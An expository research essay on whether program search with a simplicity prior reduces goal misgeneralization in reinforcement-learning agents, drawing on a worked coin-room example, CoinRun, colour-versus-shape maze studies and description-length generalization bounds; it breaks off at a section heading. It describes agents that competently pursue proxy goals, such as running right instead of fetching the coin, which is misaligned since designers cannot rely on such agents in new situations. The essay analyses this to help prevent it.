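# Does searching over short programs reduce goal misgeneralization in learned agents?

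## The question, with a small worked example

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by scoring the outcomes of its actions with a reward function and adjusting the agent so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. The designers choose a reward that matches the goal they intend the agent to pursue. An agent can also earn that reward by pursuing a proxy, a different goal that coincided with the intended one throughout training. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the two goals require different behavior in a new situation and the agent remains capable but pursues the proxy. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one, an agent in the video game CoinRun kept running to the end of the level after the coin had been moved elsewhere.

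One proposed remedy is to write the agent's behavior as an explicit program and search over possible programs, preferring short ones. The hope is that the intended goal has a shorter description than its proxies, so the search will favor it. Whether this works depends on details that are easiest to see in an example small enough to count by hand.

Goal misgeneralization can look like two other failures, loss of capability and specification gaming, in which the designers reward the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a certain order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the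 agent skillfully followed the new partner around the obstacles despite repeated penalties. This was not specification gaming, because the designers had correctly rewarded only the right order, but following the partner and visiting the spheres in order had earned the same reward during training.

The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world responds and a learned estimate of reward. Improving the world model probably reduces incompetence, but if the reward estimate is biased, it also makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

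### Policies as programs

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it observes. In a neural policy, that rule is stored in the weights of a neural network, while in a program policy it is written as code, logical rules or a decision tree.

Program policies are usually written in a domain-specific language, a small programming language whose primitives determine what the program can observe and do. *DiPRL* (2026), which presents a method for learning such policies, divides its language into perceptions (tests on the current state), control flow (if, then, else) and actions. The language for Karel, a family of grid-world tasks, has perceptions such as `frontIsClear`, actions such as `move` and `turnLeft`, and loops. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) stress in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* that the perceptions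 define what the agent can observe. If no primitive reports the color of a wall, no program in the language can depend on that color.

Program search then runs programs that the grammar allows in the training levels and keeps the ones that score well. Some systems enumerate programs by brute force. Others first learn a map of the program space that places programs with similar behavior close together, then search that map.

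### The coin room

Take an open room of ten by ten squares. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and picks up the coin by stepping on it. In every training level the coin lies at the right end of the bottom row. The designers want the agent to reach the coin wherever it is. A program runs once, from the start of the level, and the language has at most 16 tokens, so 4 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. A program's description length is then 4 bits times its number of tokens. Here are a proxy program and an intended one:

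```
while clear_right do right end
while not at_coin do if coin_right right else up end
```

The first program walks right until it meets the wall. It has 5 tokens, so 20 bits, and doesn't refer to the coin. The second program uses the test `coin_right`, which is true when the coin is in a column further right. It walks right until it is in the coin's column, then climbs until it reaches the coin. Starting from the bottom left corner, this works for every coin position in the room. The second program has 10 tokens, so 40 bits.

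A simplicity prior gives a program of $L$ bits a weight of about $2^{-L}$ before any data arrive. The formula comes from a counting argument, which Grünwald (2004) sets out in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*: there are only $2^m$ binary strings of length $m$, so at most $2^m$ things can have a description that long, and short descriptions are scarce. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, state the exact condition, known as the Kraft inequality:

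$$\sum_f 2^{-\ell(f)} \le 1,$$

where $\ell(f)$ is the length of rule $f$. Lengths that satisfy it can serve as the lengths of a code in which no description is the beginning of another, and the weights $2^{-\ell(f)}$ then behave like probabilities. In the coin room the prior odds of proxy to intended program are

$$\frac{2^{-20}}{2^{-40}} = 2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576,$$

or about a million to one in favor of the proxy.

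Both programs score perfectly on every training level, so each level multiplies these odds by 1, and ten thousand more levels of the same kind would not change them. The minimum description length (MDL) principle chooses the program that minimizes its own length plus the bits needed to correct its errors on the data. Neither program makes errors, so MDL also chooses the shorter one.

Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on every training input but has a shorter description. In one of their examples, the intended rule accepts strings made of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones. Among strings of up to four characters, only 01 and 0011 qualify, and a rule that lists those two can be shorter than one that compares the counts. An MDL learner may return the list, which rejects every longer string it should accept.

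Like the proxy, `while coin_right do right end` is 20 bits long and fits every training level. It uses the coin's position, but if the coin is higher up, the agent stops directly underneath it. So the programs that fit include partial successes as well as the two goals being compared.

### The same goals in other words

We now add the primitives `go_to`, `coin` and `corner` (the bottom right corner) to the language. The vocabulary still fits within 16 tokens, so each token still takes 4 bits. The intended goal becomes `go_to coin` and the proxy becomes `go_to corner`, each 8 bits long. The odds between them drop from a million to one to exactly even, so an MDL learner has to break the tie by some rule unrelated to either goal.

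The room, the coin and the training levels stayed the same. A program's description length depends on the language it is written in, and changing the primitives can change that length a great deal. The program-learning system *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) builds its own library of functions as it solves tasks. With that library, it finds a list-sorting program of 5 function calls in under ten minutes. Rewritten in the starting primitives, the same program takes 32 calls, and brute-force search would need more than $10^{72}$ years to find it. A simplicity prior over programs written with the learned library is therefore very different from one over programs written in the starting primitives.

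Equally simple rules can also fit the same training data outside toy rooms. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) discusses a network that tells cats from dogs. Two hypotheses can fit its training photos equally well and be nearly equally easy to represent, yet give opposite answers on the test photos. Shah and colleagues built a case with no neural network. Their assistant books flights by searching for three weights (on price, stops and night travel) that explain a customer's past choices. The true weights are −1, −5 and −3. In the training choices she always took a non-stop flight over one with a stop, so weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain her choices just as well, and with those the assistant books her an expensive flight at night. The search was explicit and anyone can read the rule it found, but that didn't prevent the error, because two sets of small whole numbers fit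 her choices and the search happened to find the wrong one.

What would separate the goals is a distinguishing level, one in which pursuing the proxy and pursuing the intended goal give different results. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make this precise. Write $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the true goal $R$, and $\tilde R$ for the proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if

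$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

that is, if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Such a level never gives a training signal against pursuing the proxy well. Every training level in the coin room is of this kind. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) works with a stricter condition, in which the two goals have exactly the same best policies in every training situation. It proves that a training process which may return any capable agent that does optimally in training may return one that misgeneralizes. That is a result about what can happen. A simplicity prior is an attempt to make it unlikely, and in the coin room's first language it makes it likelier.

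### Length, vocabulary, readability, data

When a program policy generalizes better than a neural one, the program's brevity is only one possible cause. In the coin room, we can vary the possible causes separately.

If we remove `clear_right` from the original language, no program can test for the wall, so the wall-seeking proxy disappears. The shortest loop that fits training is then `while coin_right do right end`, which finds the coin anywhere on the bottom row. The preference for short programs is the same as before, so the agent's improvement comes from the change in vocabulary.

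In a real experiment along these lines, Yang and colleagues trained transformers of one design to evaluate arithmetic expressions, using the same underlying worked solutions. One model read the whole solution so far, and the other read only the subproblem at hand. On solutions 1.5 to 2 times as long as the longest allowed in training, the model with the full view got 14.2% of final answers right, and the model with the restricted view got 99.6%. Because these networks came from ordinary training rather than a search for short rules, the gap is evidence about restricting what a learner can see, but little evidence about the effect of brevity.

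Readability works differently because it helps only after the search has returned a program, and only if somebody reads the program, recognizes the problem and acts on it. Anyone who reads `while clear_right do right end` will notice that the coin is missing, and can reject the program before the agent runs. But `while coin_right do right end` might well get past a hurried reader, since it does mention the coin.

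More varied data is the most direct of the four. If one training level puts the coin in the middle of the room and a program must score perfectly, both 20-bit programs are ruled out, however heavily the prior weighted them. A neural policy trained on that level would get the same signal. If researchers add such levels while switching to programs, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the switch.

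### The case for the hope

So far the proxy has been a one-line rule. Optimists instead picture the intended goal as one compact rule, and anything else that fits the training data as a list of special cases.

The coin room can be made to look like that too. Suppose we keep `go_to`, but half the training rooms have red walls and the coin in the bottom right corner, while the other half have blue walls and the coin in the top left. Adding the primitives `red_walls` and `far_corner` brings the vocabulary to 16. Now `go_to corner` fails in half the rooms. A program that ignores the coin has to be `if red_walls go_to corner else go_to far_corner`, which is 7 tokens, or 28 bits. The intended `go_to coin` still takes 8 bits. The odds are again $2^{20}$, but now in favor of the intended goal. Varying the levels ruled out `go_to corner`, and the preference for short programs then favored `go_to coin`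 over the longer proxy.

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, offer experimental support. They trained a small network to copy points near four corners of a cube, and it also copied points near the other four, which it had never seen. They then trained over a hundred rival networks to copy correctly around the first four corners and do something else around the rest. The rivals consistently had larger weights, the measure of complexity used here. This is encouraging, but every rival was built to follow different rules in different regions, whereas "go to the corner" is a single rule that applies everywhere. The paper's theorems also assume that the true model is the simplest one that fits, and whether that holds for goals is the point in dispute.

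Ngo and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity might favor broad goals, because "follow instructions" may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions in English". This preference helps when the unwanted goal has the extra restriction. But if the intended goal has it, as in "be helpful, except with crimes", dropping the exception makes the goal shorter to describe and turns it into the proxy. They acknowledge that training favors simple goals "but not necessarily desirable ones".

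Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, found both effects in one set of experiments. Their networks judged whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5, and could also use the digit's color or a watermark, each linked to the answer in training. With little data, the networks relied on color, the simple cue, and switched to the digit's shape only as examples accumulated. The watermarks predicted the answer better than shape did but took a lot of memorizing. In the watermark experiments, the networks used shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks once examples were plentiful. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The paper measures simplicity by how few examples a network needs to learn a rule, not by program length, so the result applies to program search only by analogy.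 It still suggests that a preference for simplicity is neither always helpful nor always harmful.

### What would count as evidence

The cleanest test would hold the vocabulary, observations and training levels fixed, vary only the preference for short programs, and run the agents on distinguishing levels. It would support the hope if the learner with the stronger preference pursued the intended goal more often, and count against it if the shortest fitting programs repeatedly turned out to be proxies. If an advantage over neural policies vanished once those policies received the same inputs, it could not be attributed to brevity. Rajabpour and colleagues raise this last concern about published comparisons, in which the neural agent often received much more input.

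The designers also have to fix the vocabulary before they know which programs the search will select. Otherwise, someone could add a `fetch_coin` token that shortens the intended goal to 4 bits, and the method would appear to succeed only because the programmer had already solved the problem.

An agent that stands still in the new levels has lost its capability, so its failure there is not evidence about its goal. An agent can also collect the coin without seeking it. If the coin lands at random on any of the 99 squares other than the start, the wall-seeking program still picks it up one time in eleven, because 9 of those squares lie on the bottom row. Langosco and colleagues computed a similar baseline for CoinRun, the rate at which an agent that treats the coin as invisible would run into it anyway. Testing one agent in one altered level would also show little. Claims about what a learning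 method tends to do need something closer to the breadth of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

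## What neural agents learn when two goals fit the training levels

To judge whether program search reduces goal misgeneralization, we need to know how badly neural agents misgeneralize without it, and what determines which goal they pursue. The first evidence comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level, has to get past monsters and lava, and is rewarded only for touching a coin.

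### Moving the coin

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is an early version of the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization. In it, Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained a neural policy for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always at the far right. They then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles on its way to the end of the level but picked up the coin only by accident.

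Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of them. That sounds like partial success until one sees their baseline, a script that chooses at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. The script got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent's extra 3.63 points may reflect nothing more than its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. So a program policy that collected 60% of the moved coins in this test would be hardly any improvement. (Koch and colleagues scored their runs differently, so percentages from the two papers can't be compared directly.)

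Randomizing the coin's position in a small share of training levels makes agents much less likely to finish without it. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed at random 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the time, then tested all of them with the coin always placed at random. They counted capability failures (dying or getting stuck) separately from goal failures (reaching the end of the level without the coin). Goal failures became rarer as the share of randomly placed coins rose. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the same graph. A commenter, adamShimi, read it as a threefold drop in goal failures from the first 2% alone, and noticed that capability failures had become more frequent. One guess was that a few randomly placed coins teach the agent that running right isn't enough, without teaching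 it how to do anything harder.

Shah and colleagues got a similar result by training an agent with coins spread evenly over only the rightmost 20% of the level. The agent went on to collect coins placed anywhere.

Armstrong and colleagues tried a different fix. They let an agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, produced two reward functions that fitted the original training, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at a typical picture for each and picked the coin. After more training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two rewards, without the human choice, got it in 65.42%. The improvement came from seeing levels in which the goals differ and from one human judgment about which goal was meant. Someone who reads a program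 before running it supplies a similar judgment, but ACE also showed the person the rival goal, which a search that returns a single program doesn't do.

### Why "go right" won

Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to run to the end because always moving right is a simple policy in terms of actions. They explain a maze experiment the same way. During training, the agent had to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. adamShimi objected that finding the way through a maze to a corner is much more complicated than always moving right. The objection seems fair. The corner may still be easier to learn than the cheese, but the explanation has to be about the difference between the two goals, which nobody measured.

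Simplicity is also only one of the factors that Koch and colleagues list. Another is how often the agent achieves a goal. In their "keys and chests" game, the agent picks up keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory. The agent picks up keys more often than it receives reward, and in training the two went together, which may be why it learned to value keys. A program's description length doesn't depend on how often its goal is achieved, and programs for "collect keys" and "open chests" could easily be equally long.

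The CoinRun agent may not even have learned a single goal. Its network has two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. In the 2022 version of the paper, Koch and colleagues checked the critic on 950 images. Its estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials. The critic had learned something like "reach the wall" and the actor something like "move right", so there is no single goal whose description one could measure and compare with that of "get the coin".

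Inspecting the network didn't settle the matter either. *Understanding RL Vision* had found that a CoinRun agent seemed to attach value to the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels where the coin had been moved, that value had generally disappeared. Jacob Hilton, who worked on the earlier study, pointed out that the new levels came from a slightly different version of the game, which may explain part of the difference.

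### Colour, shape and the green channel

When neither goal has a fixed position, the agent's choice between them can depend on details that no designer would consider part of a goal. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, so it seemed to prefer colour to shape. In the later version, they trained the agent on a yellow line and tested it with a yellow gem and a red line, and it again chose the yellow gem.

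Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this by training more than 1,000 agents. They first found that the comparison was flawed, because shrinking the image to the size the agent receives made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. So they drew new objects and built a simpler maze. Most of the first 100 agents, which differed only in random seed, still chose the yellow gem over the red line.

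When the red line was replaced with a green one, many agents chose the line. The researchers attribute this to color rather than shape. The network receives each pixel as red, green and blue values, and yellow combines red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either value. In their account, an agent that happened to learn the green value would respond to a green line but not a red one. When offered a red line and a green line on black backgrounds, agents split roughly evenly. An agent's choice in that test partly predicted its choice between the yellow gem and the red line ($R^2 = 0.56$).

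The seed can also produce rare preferences. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Someone who trained only a handful of agents would probably not see this.

These results don't look like a preference for the goal with the shorter description, because the length of "go to the yellow thing" didn't change with the seed.

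### 108 agents in mazes

The broadest evidence comes from Jason Brown and Edward Young, who published *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* in May 2026. They trained agents to reach the one object in random eight-by-eight mazes. The object was a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue, which makes 12 possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal, then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy on a second goal, which was one of the four shapes in red or black. This produced 108 agents, 12 trained on one goal and 96 trained on two.

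For the tests, the researchers added a new colour and two new shapes, for 24 objects in all. Each pair of different objects made one test environment, giving $\binom{24}{2} = 276$ environments. Each agent played 100 episodes in each environment, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

The agents chose between objects consistently enough for it to be useful to talk about their goals, even though training had never required them to choose. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess player's Elo rating. When fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairings, the scores predicted with 89.73% accuracy which object it reached more often in the remaining quarter, excluding near-ties. This accuracy is an average over 298 agents, including some trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze.

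Shape usually outweighed colour, the reverse of the result in the earlier mazes. The experiments used different networks, image sizes and colours, so the reversal is hard to attribute to one cause. The pattern also had exceptions within this study. The agent trained on a red cross strongly favoured crosses over red things, but the one trained on a red diamond strongly favoured red and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, was the weakest of the trained features.

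Goals learned early tended to persist. An agent trained on a blue object and then on a red cross kept strong preferences for blue and for the first object's shape, although the second stage never rewarded either. When the two goals shared a feature, learning the first also interfered with learning the second. An agent first trained on a red object and then on the red cross developed a much weaker preference for the cross shape than an agent trained on the red cross from the start.

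### Predicting the preferences

Brown and Young also tried to predict these preferences from the list of training goals alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them.

Each object becomes a vector $\phi$ with a 1 for every feature it has and a 0 for the rest. The model gives an object the value

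$$v(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where $w$ holds the ten changing numbers and $S$ is a fixed table that sets how fast each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects the others. In a maze with objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted chance of reaching $a$ first is

$$\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1},$$

with the 1 standing for reaching neither. Simulated training then takes 100 small steps, each of which changes $w$ so as to make the training goal more likely. For a goal $g$ alone in the maze, the predicted chance of reaching it is $p = e^{v_g}/(e^{v_g}+1)$, and each step follows the gradient

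$$p\,(1-p)\,(1-\tau v_g)\,S^{T}\phi_g.$$

Here the value stops growing at $v_g = 1/\tau$. A second training stage starts from the parameters learned in the first.

The formula accounts for both effects of early goals. Every step moves $w$ in the direction $S^{T}\phi_g$, so training on a second goal that has little in common with the first leaves most of the first goal's value in place. The factor $1-\tau v_g$ also shrinks as the goal's value grows. If the agent already values red, a red cross starts with much of its final value, so training adds little value to the cross shape.

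The researchers fitted $S$, $\tau$ and a starting value (57 numbers in total) to the choices of all 298 agents at once. The fitted table can be used by hand. If $w$ starts at zero, training on $g$ gives another object $\phi'$ this fraction of the goal's own value:

$$\frac{\phi' \cdot SS^{T}\phi_g}{\phi_g \cdot SS^{T}\phi_g}.$$

For an agent trained on a red cross, this is 63% for a blue cross and 29% for a red diamond, so the model predicts that the agent will follow the shape.

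The method correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of the clear-cut cases, or 79.03% when the prediction left out the option of reaching neither object. These figures are not directly comparable with the 89.73% above, because the Elo scores used the agent's own test choices. A version that considered only the last training stage scored 77.28% and 71.69%. A version that considered both stages but ignored their order scored 87.10%, almost as high as the full method, so the order explains only a small part of the variation. All the agents used the same kind of network, and each had a single random seed. Given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found about seeds, repeating the same training could well produce different preferences in some cases.

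Suppose a program search were run on the same training mazes, in a language with one-token tests for `red` and `cross`. The programs `go_to red` and `go_to cross` are equally long, and both reach a lone red cross every time. A simplicity prior therefore ranks them equally, whereas the network's training clearly favors the cross. If the language also had a token for `object`, `go_to object` would tie with them, while a program that required both red and cross would be longer and so rank lower. Unlike `go_to object`, the neural agents typically didn't pursue most unfamiliar objects.

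If the language could read only raw pixels, a preference for short programs would favour colour, because checking for a high red value takes a few tokens and recognizing a cross takes many. This bias is separate from a network's bias toward features it learns easily, and the two can favour different features.

### Simplicity bias in networks

Neural networks have their own simplicity bias, a tendency to fit training data with a simple function when more complex functions would fit equally well. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two kinds of evidence for it: networks fit simpler functions earlier in training, and most settings of a network's weights produce simple functions. This gives developers some reason to hope that a model trained on slightly faulty feedback will still learn the intended behavior, because fitting scattered errors would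 need a more complex function. This reason is weaker when the errors are systematic. If graders regularly reward answers that agree with the user, "agree with the user" is also a simple rule that fits much of the feedback.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested what happens when one changes the bias. Earlier work had traced it largely to the activation function, the small fixed formula that each unit of a network applies to its summed input. The standard choice, ReLU, turns negative inputs into zero and passes positive ones through unchanged. The researchers measured a network's complexity by how much its output $f$ varies along straight lines between pairs of training examples:

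$$TV(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x_1,x_2}\int_{x_1}^{x_2} |f'(x)|\,dx.$$

A function that rises and falls many times gets a high score. In practice, the straight line between the two end values was subtracted first, so a linear function scores zero.

They then learned new activation functions from data. Each one is a chain of line segments through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trains a network from scratch with the function held fixed, and an outer loop adjusts the points to lower the network's error on separate validation data.

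One of their tests closely resembles the choice between two goals. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of an object, and in training either half was enough to give the right label. The ReLU network relied entirely on the digits, and its accuracy was at chance (10%) when the researchers made the digits random so that only the photographs predicted the label. An activation function learned for the purpose made the network rely more on the photographs, but accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on unambiguous photographs. With enough training, the network went back to relying mainly on the digits.

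So changing the bias can change which cue a network uses. But the outer loop had chosen that activation function using validation images in which only the photographs predicted the label. Those images are equivalent to distinguishing levels, because they provided the method with information about which cue was intended, even though the network never trained on them.

A weaker bias toward simplicity also helped on several tasks without competing cues. When networks had to output an image's label as a number, learned activation functions raised accuracy from 42.9% to 54.1% on photographs of house numbers. On 16 datasets of tabular data, they closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees, although the simpler functions were still best on some of those datasets. On ordinary image classification, they barely helped and closely resembled the activation functions already in common use.

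The most telling case for program search is modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 27. The program for this rule is about as short as a program can be. But as the inputs increase, the answer keeps jumping back to zero, and ReLU networks learned the rule very late or not at all. A network with a learned activation function learned it about ten times faster. A rule that is short as a program can therefore be complex for a network, and results about one kind of simplicity may not hold for the other.

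### What carries over to program search

There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these results to programs. A search that enumerates programs from the shortest upward has no earlier training stage that could leave preferences behind, and it has no random seed, so it returns the same program every time. That makes its errors easier to reproduce, but if the shortest fitting program is a proxy, running the search again won't help. Searches that start from an earlier program, or reuse a library built on earlier tasks, could show something like the persistence that Brown and Young found, though their experiments don't show how much.

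The need for levels that distinguish the two goals does carry over, and we can estimate how much a few of them would help a program search. Suppose the coin is placed at random in 2% of 100,000 CoinRun levels. A policy that misses moved coins as often as the agent of Armstrong and colleagues would fail in about 820 levels. Recording which levels those are takes nearly 7,000 bits, so an MDL learner would prefer a program that always gets the coin, unless it was some 7,000 bits longer than the one that ignores it. In the coin room, the difference in length was 20 bits.

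A preference for short programs hardly matters when the training levels distinguish the two goals. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels also removed most of the neural agents' goal failures.

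## What description-length generalization bounds promise

Designers can't add levels that expose a proxy they haven't thought of, but learning theory seems to offer a reason to trust short programs even without such levels. A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a learned rule does on new data than on its training data. In bounds based on description length, the limit is tighter for shorter rules.

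### Deriving the bound

Start with a single program, chosen before anyone looks at the training levels. Its true error $E$ is the chance that it fails in a level drawn from some fixed distribution. Its training error $\hat E$ is the share of failures among $n$ training levels drawn independently from that distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random quantities, limits the chance that the training levels were misleadingly easy:

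$$P(E > \hat E + t) \le \exp(-2nt^2).$$

A program search picks a program after scoring all the candidates, and some of them may have scored well by luck. Suppose a million programs each fail in 5% of levels. Each has a probability of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, of passing all 100 training levels, so around 6,000 of them will have perfect scores.

To correct for this, let $\delta$ be the total risk of a wrong guarantee that we are willing to accept, and give each program of $L$ bits a share $2^{-L}$ of it. Setting $\exp(-2nt^2) = \delta\,2^{-L}$ and taking logarithms gives

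$$t = \sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The last step is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. Here the sum is $\sum_h \delta\, 2^{-L(h)}$, which is at most $\delta$ by the Kraft inequality. (In the coin room the inequality holds if every program is one complete statement, because then no program is the beginning of another.) With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore, every program in the language satisfies

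$$E \le \hat E + \sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Since this holds for all programs at once, it holds for whichever one the search returns, however the search found it.

### Two certificates in the coin room

Take 10,000 training levels and $\delta = 0.05$. For the 20-bit proxy, which walks right until it meets the wall, the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{13.86 + 3.00}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.029,$$

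and for the 40-bit intended program it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{27.73 + 3.00}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.039.$$

Neither program makes any training errors, so the theorem gives 95% confidence that the proxy fails in at most 2.9% of new levels and the intended program in at most 3.9%.

Both guarantees are correct, because "new levels" means levels drawn the same way as the training levels, with the coin at the right end of the bottom row, and the proxy never fails in those. When the coin is placed at random, the proxy fails in about 91% of levels, while the intended program still never fails. The theorem doesn't apply to these levels, so the failures don't contradict it.

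It may seem odd that 10,000 identical levels count for anything. For learning the goal, all but the first are redundant. What they do provide is evidence that other kinds of level are rare. This is easier to see in a sharper bound for programs with no training errors. A program with true error $E$ gets through $n$ levels with probability $(1-E)^n \le \exp(-nE)$, and the same sharing of $\delta$ gives

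$$E \le \frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

which is 0.17% for the proxy and 0.31% for the intended program. So the proxy's certificate amounts to this: levels in which walking right fails make up at most 0.17% of what the level generator produces. That is useful to know about the generator, but it doesn't help anyone tell which goal the designers meant.

Many reinforcement learning systems don't meet the theorem's conditions. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the basic bounds assume bounded losses and independent data from one distribution, and that typical reinforcement learning violates both assumptions. The coin room example avoids this problem by treating a whole run as one data point, a success or a failure. For robots, *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) likewise stresses that a meaningful guarantee depends on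 how the data were generated.

### What a bound under shift has to assume

Suppose that moved coins had made up a share $\epsilon$ of the training distribution. A program that fails in a fraction $F$ of the moved-coin levels has an overall error of at least $\epsilon F$, so

$$F \le \frac{E}{\epsilon}.$$

If 2% of the 10,000 levels had moved coins, the intended program would still make no errors. Its overall error would be at most 0.31%, and its error on moved coins at most about 15%. This guarantee weakens as $\epsilon$ shrinks and disappears at $\epsilon = 0$. A bound of this type requires that training gave the new kind of level some weight.

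Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, make a related assumption for robots. Their method belongs to PAC-Bayes theory, which extends the bound above from single programs to probability distributions over policies. The designers choose a prior distribution $P_0$ before seeing any data, training returns another distribution $P$, and the robot draws its policy from $P$. With $N$ training environments, a cost between 0 and 1, and confidence $1-\delta$,

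$$C_{\text{new}}(P) \le C_{\text{train}}(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much $P$ differs from $P_0$. If $P$ puts all its weight on one program whose prior weight was $2^{-L}$, the divergence is $L\ln 2$. The formula then differs from the earlier one only in the term with $\delta$.

In one experiment, a simulated wheeled robot drove at constant speed among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders, using 20 distance readings to steer. Its steering rule came from a set of 50, each defined by two numbers. After training in 100 environments, the bound guaranteed with 99% confidence that the robot would avoid collisions in at least 82.2% of new environments. The actual rate, estimated from 100,000 further environments, was about 91.3%.

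When a continuous family with ten adjustable weights replaced the 50 rules, the guarantee fell to 77.6%, but the actual rate rose slightly, to 92.5%. So even without a change of environment, the policy with the tighter guarantee can perform worse.

Majumdar and colleagues allow for a shift by assuming that the divergence of the test distribution from the training distribution is at most some number $B$. They first bound the expected loss in environments drawn from the training distribution, then find the highest expected test loss consistent with that bound and $B$. In their example, the average radius of the test obstacles was 0.11 meters larger than in training, a difference equal to 41% of the robot's radius, which corresponds to $B = 0.0819$. Using 5,000 training environments, they guaranteed a success rate of at least 80.3% for every shift of that size or smaller. The estimated rate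 on the larger obstacles was 91.8%. The ordinary method guaranteed 93.0% on the original obstacles, so allowing for the shift lowered the guarantee by nearly 13 percentage points.

In this example, obstacle sizes had the same range in training and testing, and only their frequencies changed. If the test distribution includes levels that had zero probability in training, such as when the coin moves for the first time after training, the divergence is infinite and no finite $B$ covers the shift.

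Ge and colleagues instead assume that the intended rule is the simplest one that fits the training data. Part of their error bound grows as $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in complexity between the true model and its simplest rival. Their complexity measures must be smooth and convex, such as the sum of squared weights, so the bound applies to program length only by analogy. By that analogy, the gap is −20 bits in the coin room's first language, zero once `go_to` is added, and +20 bits only in the version with red and blue walls. A second theorem allows rivals almost as simple as the true model if their parameters are also close to the true model's. It doesn't cover `go_to coin` and `go_to corner`, because they lead to different squares.

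Some bounds account for a shift with a separate error term. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) does this for language models trained with a learned model of human judgments. The bound's complexity term shrinks as the number of prompts grows, but the term for reward shift doesn't depend on that number, so collecting more of the same data doesn't remove it.

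### Short programs fitted to noisy data

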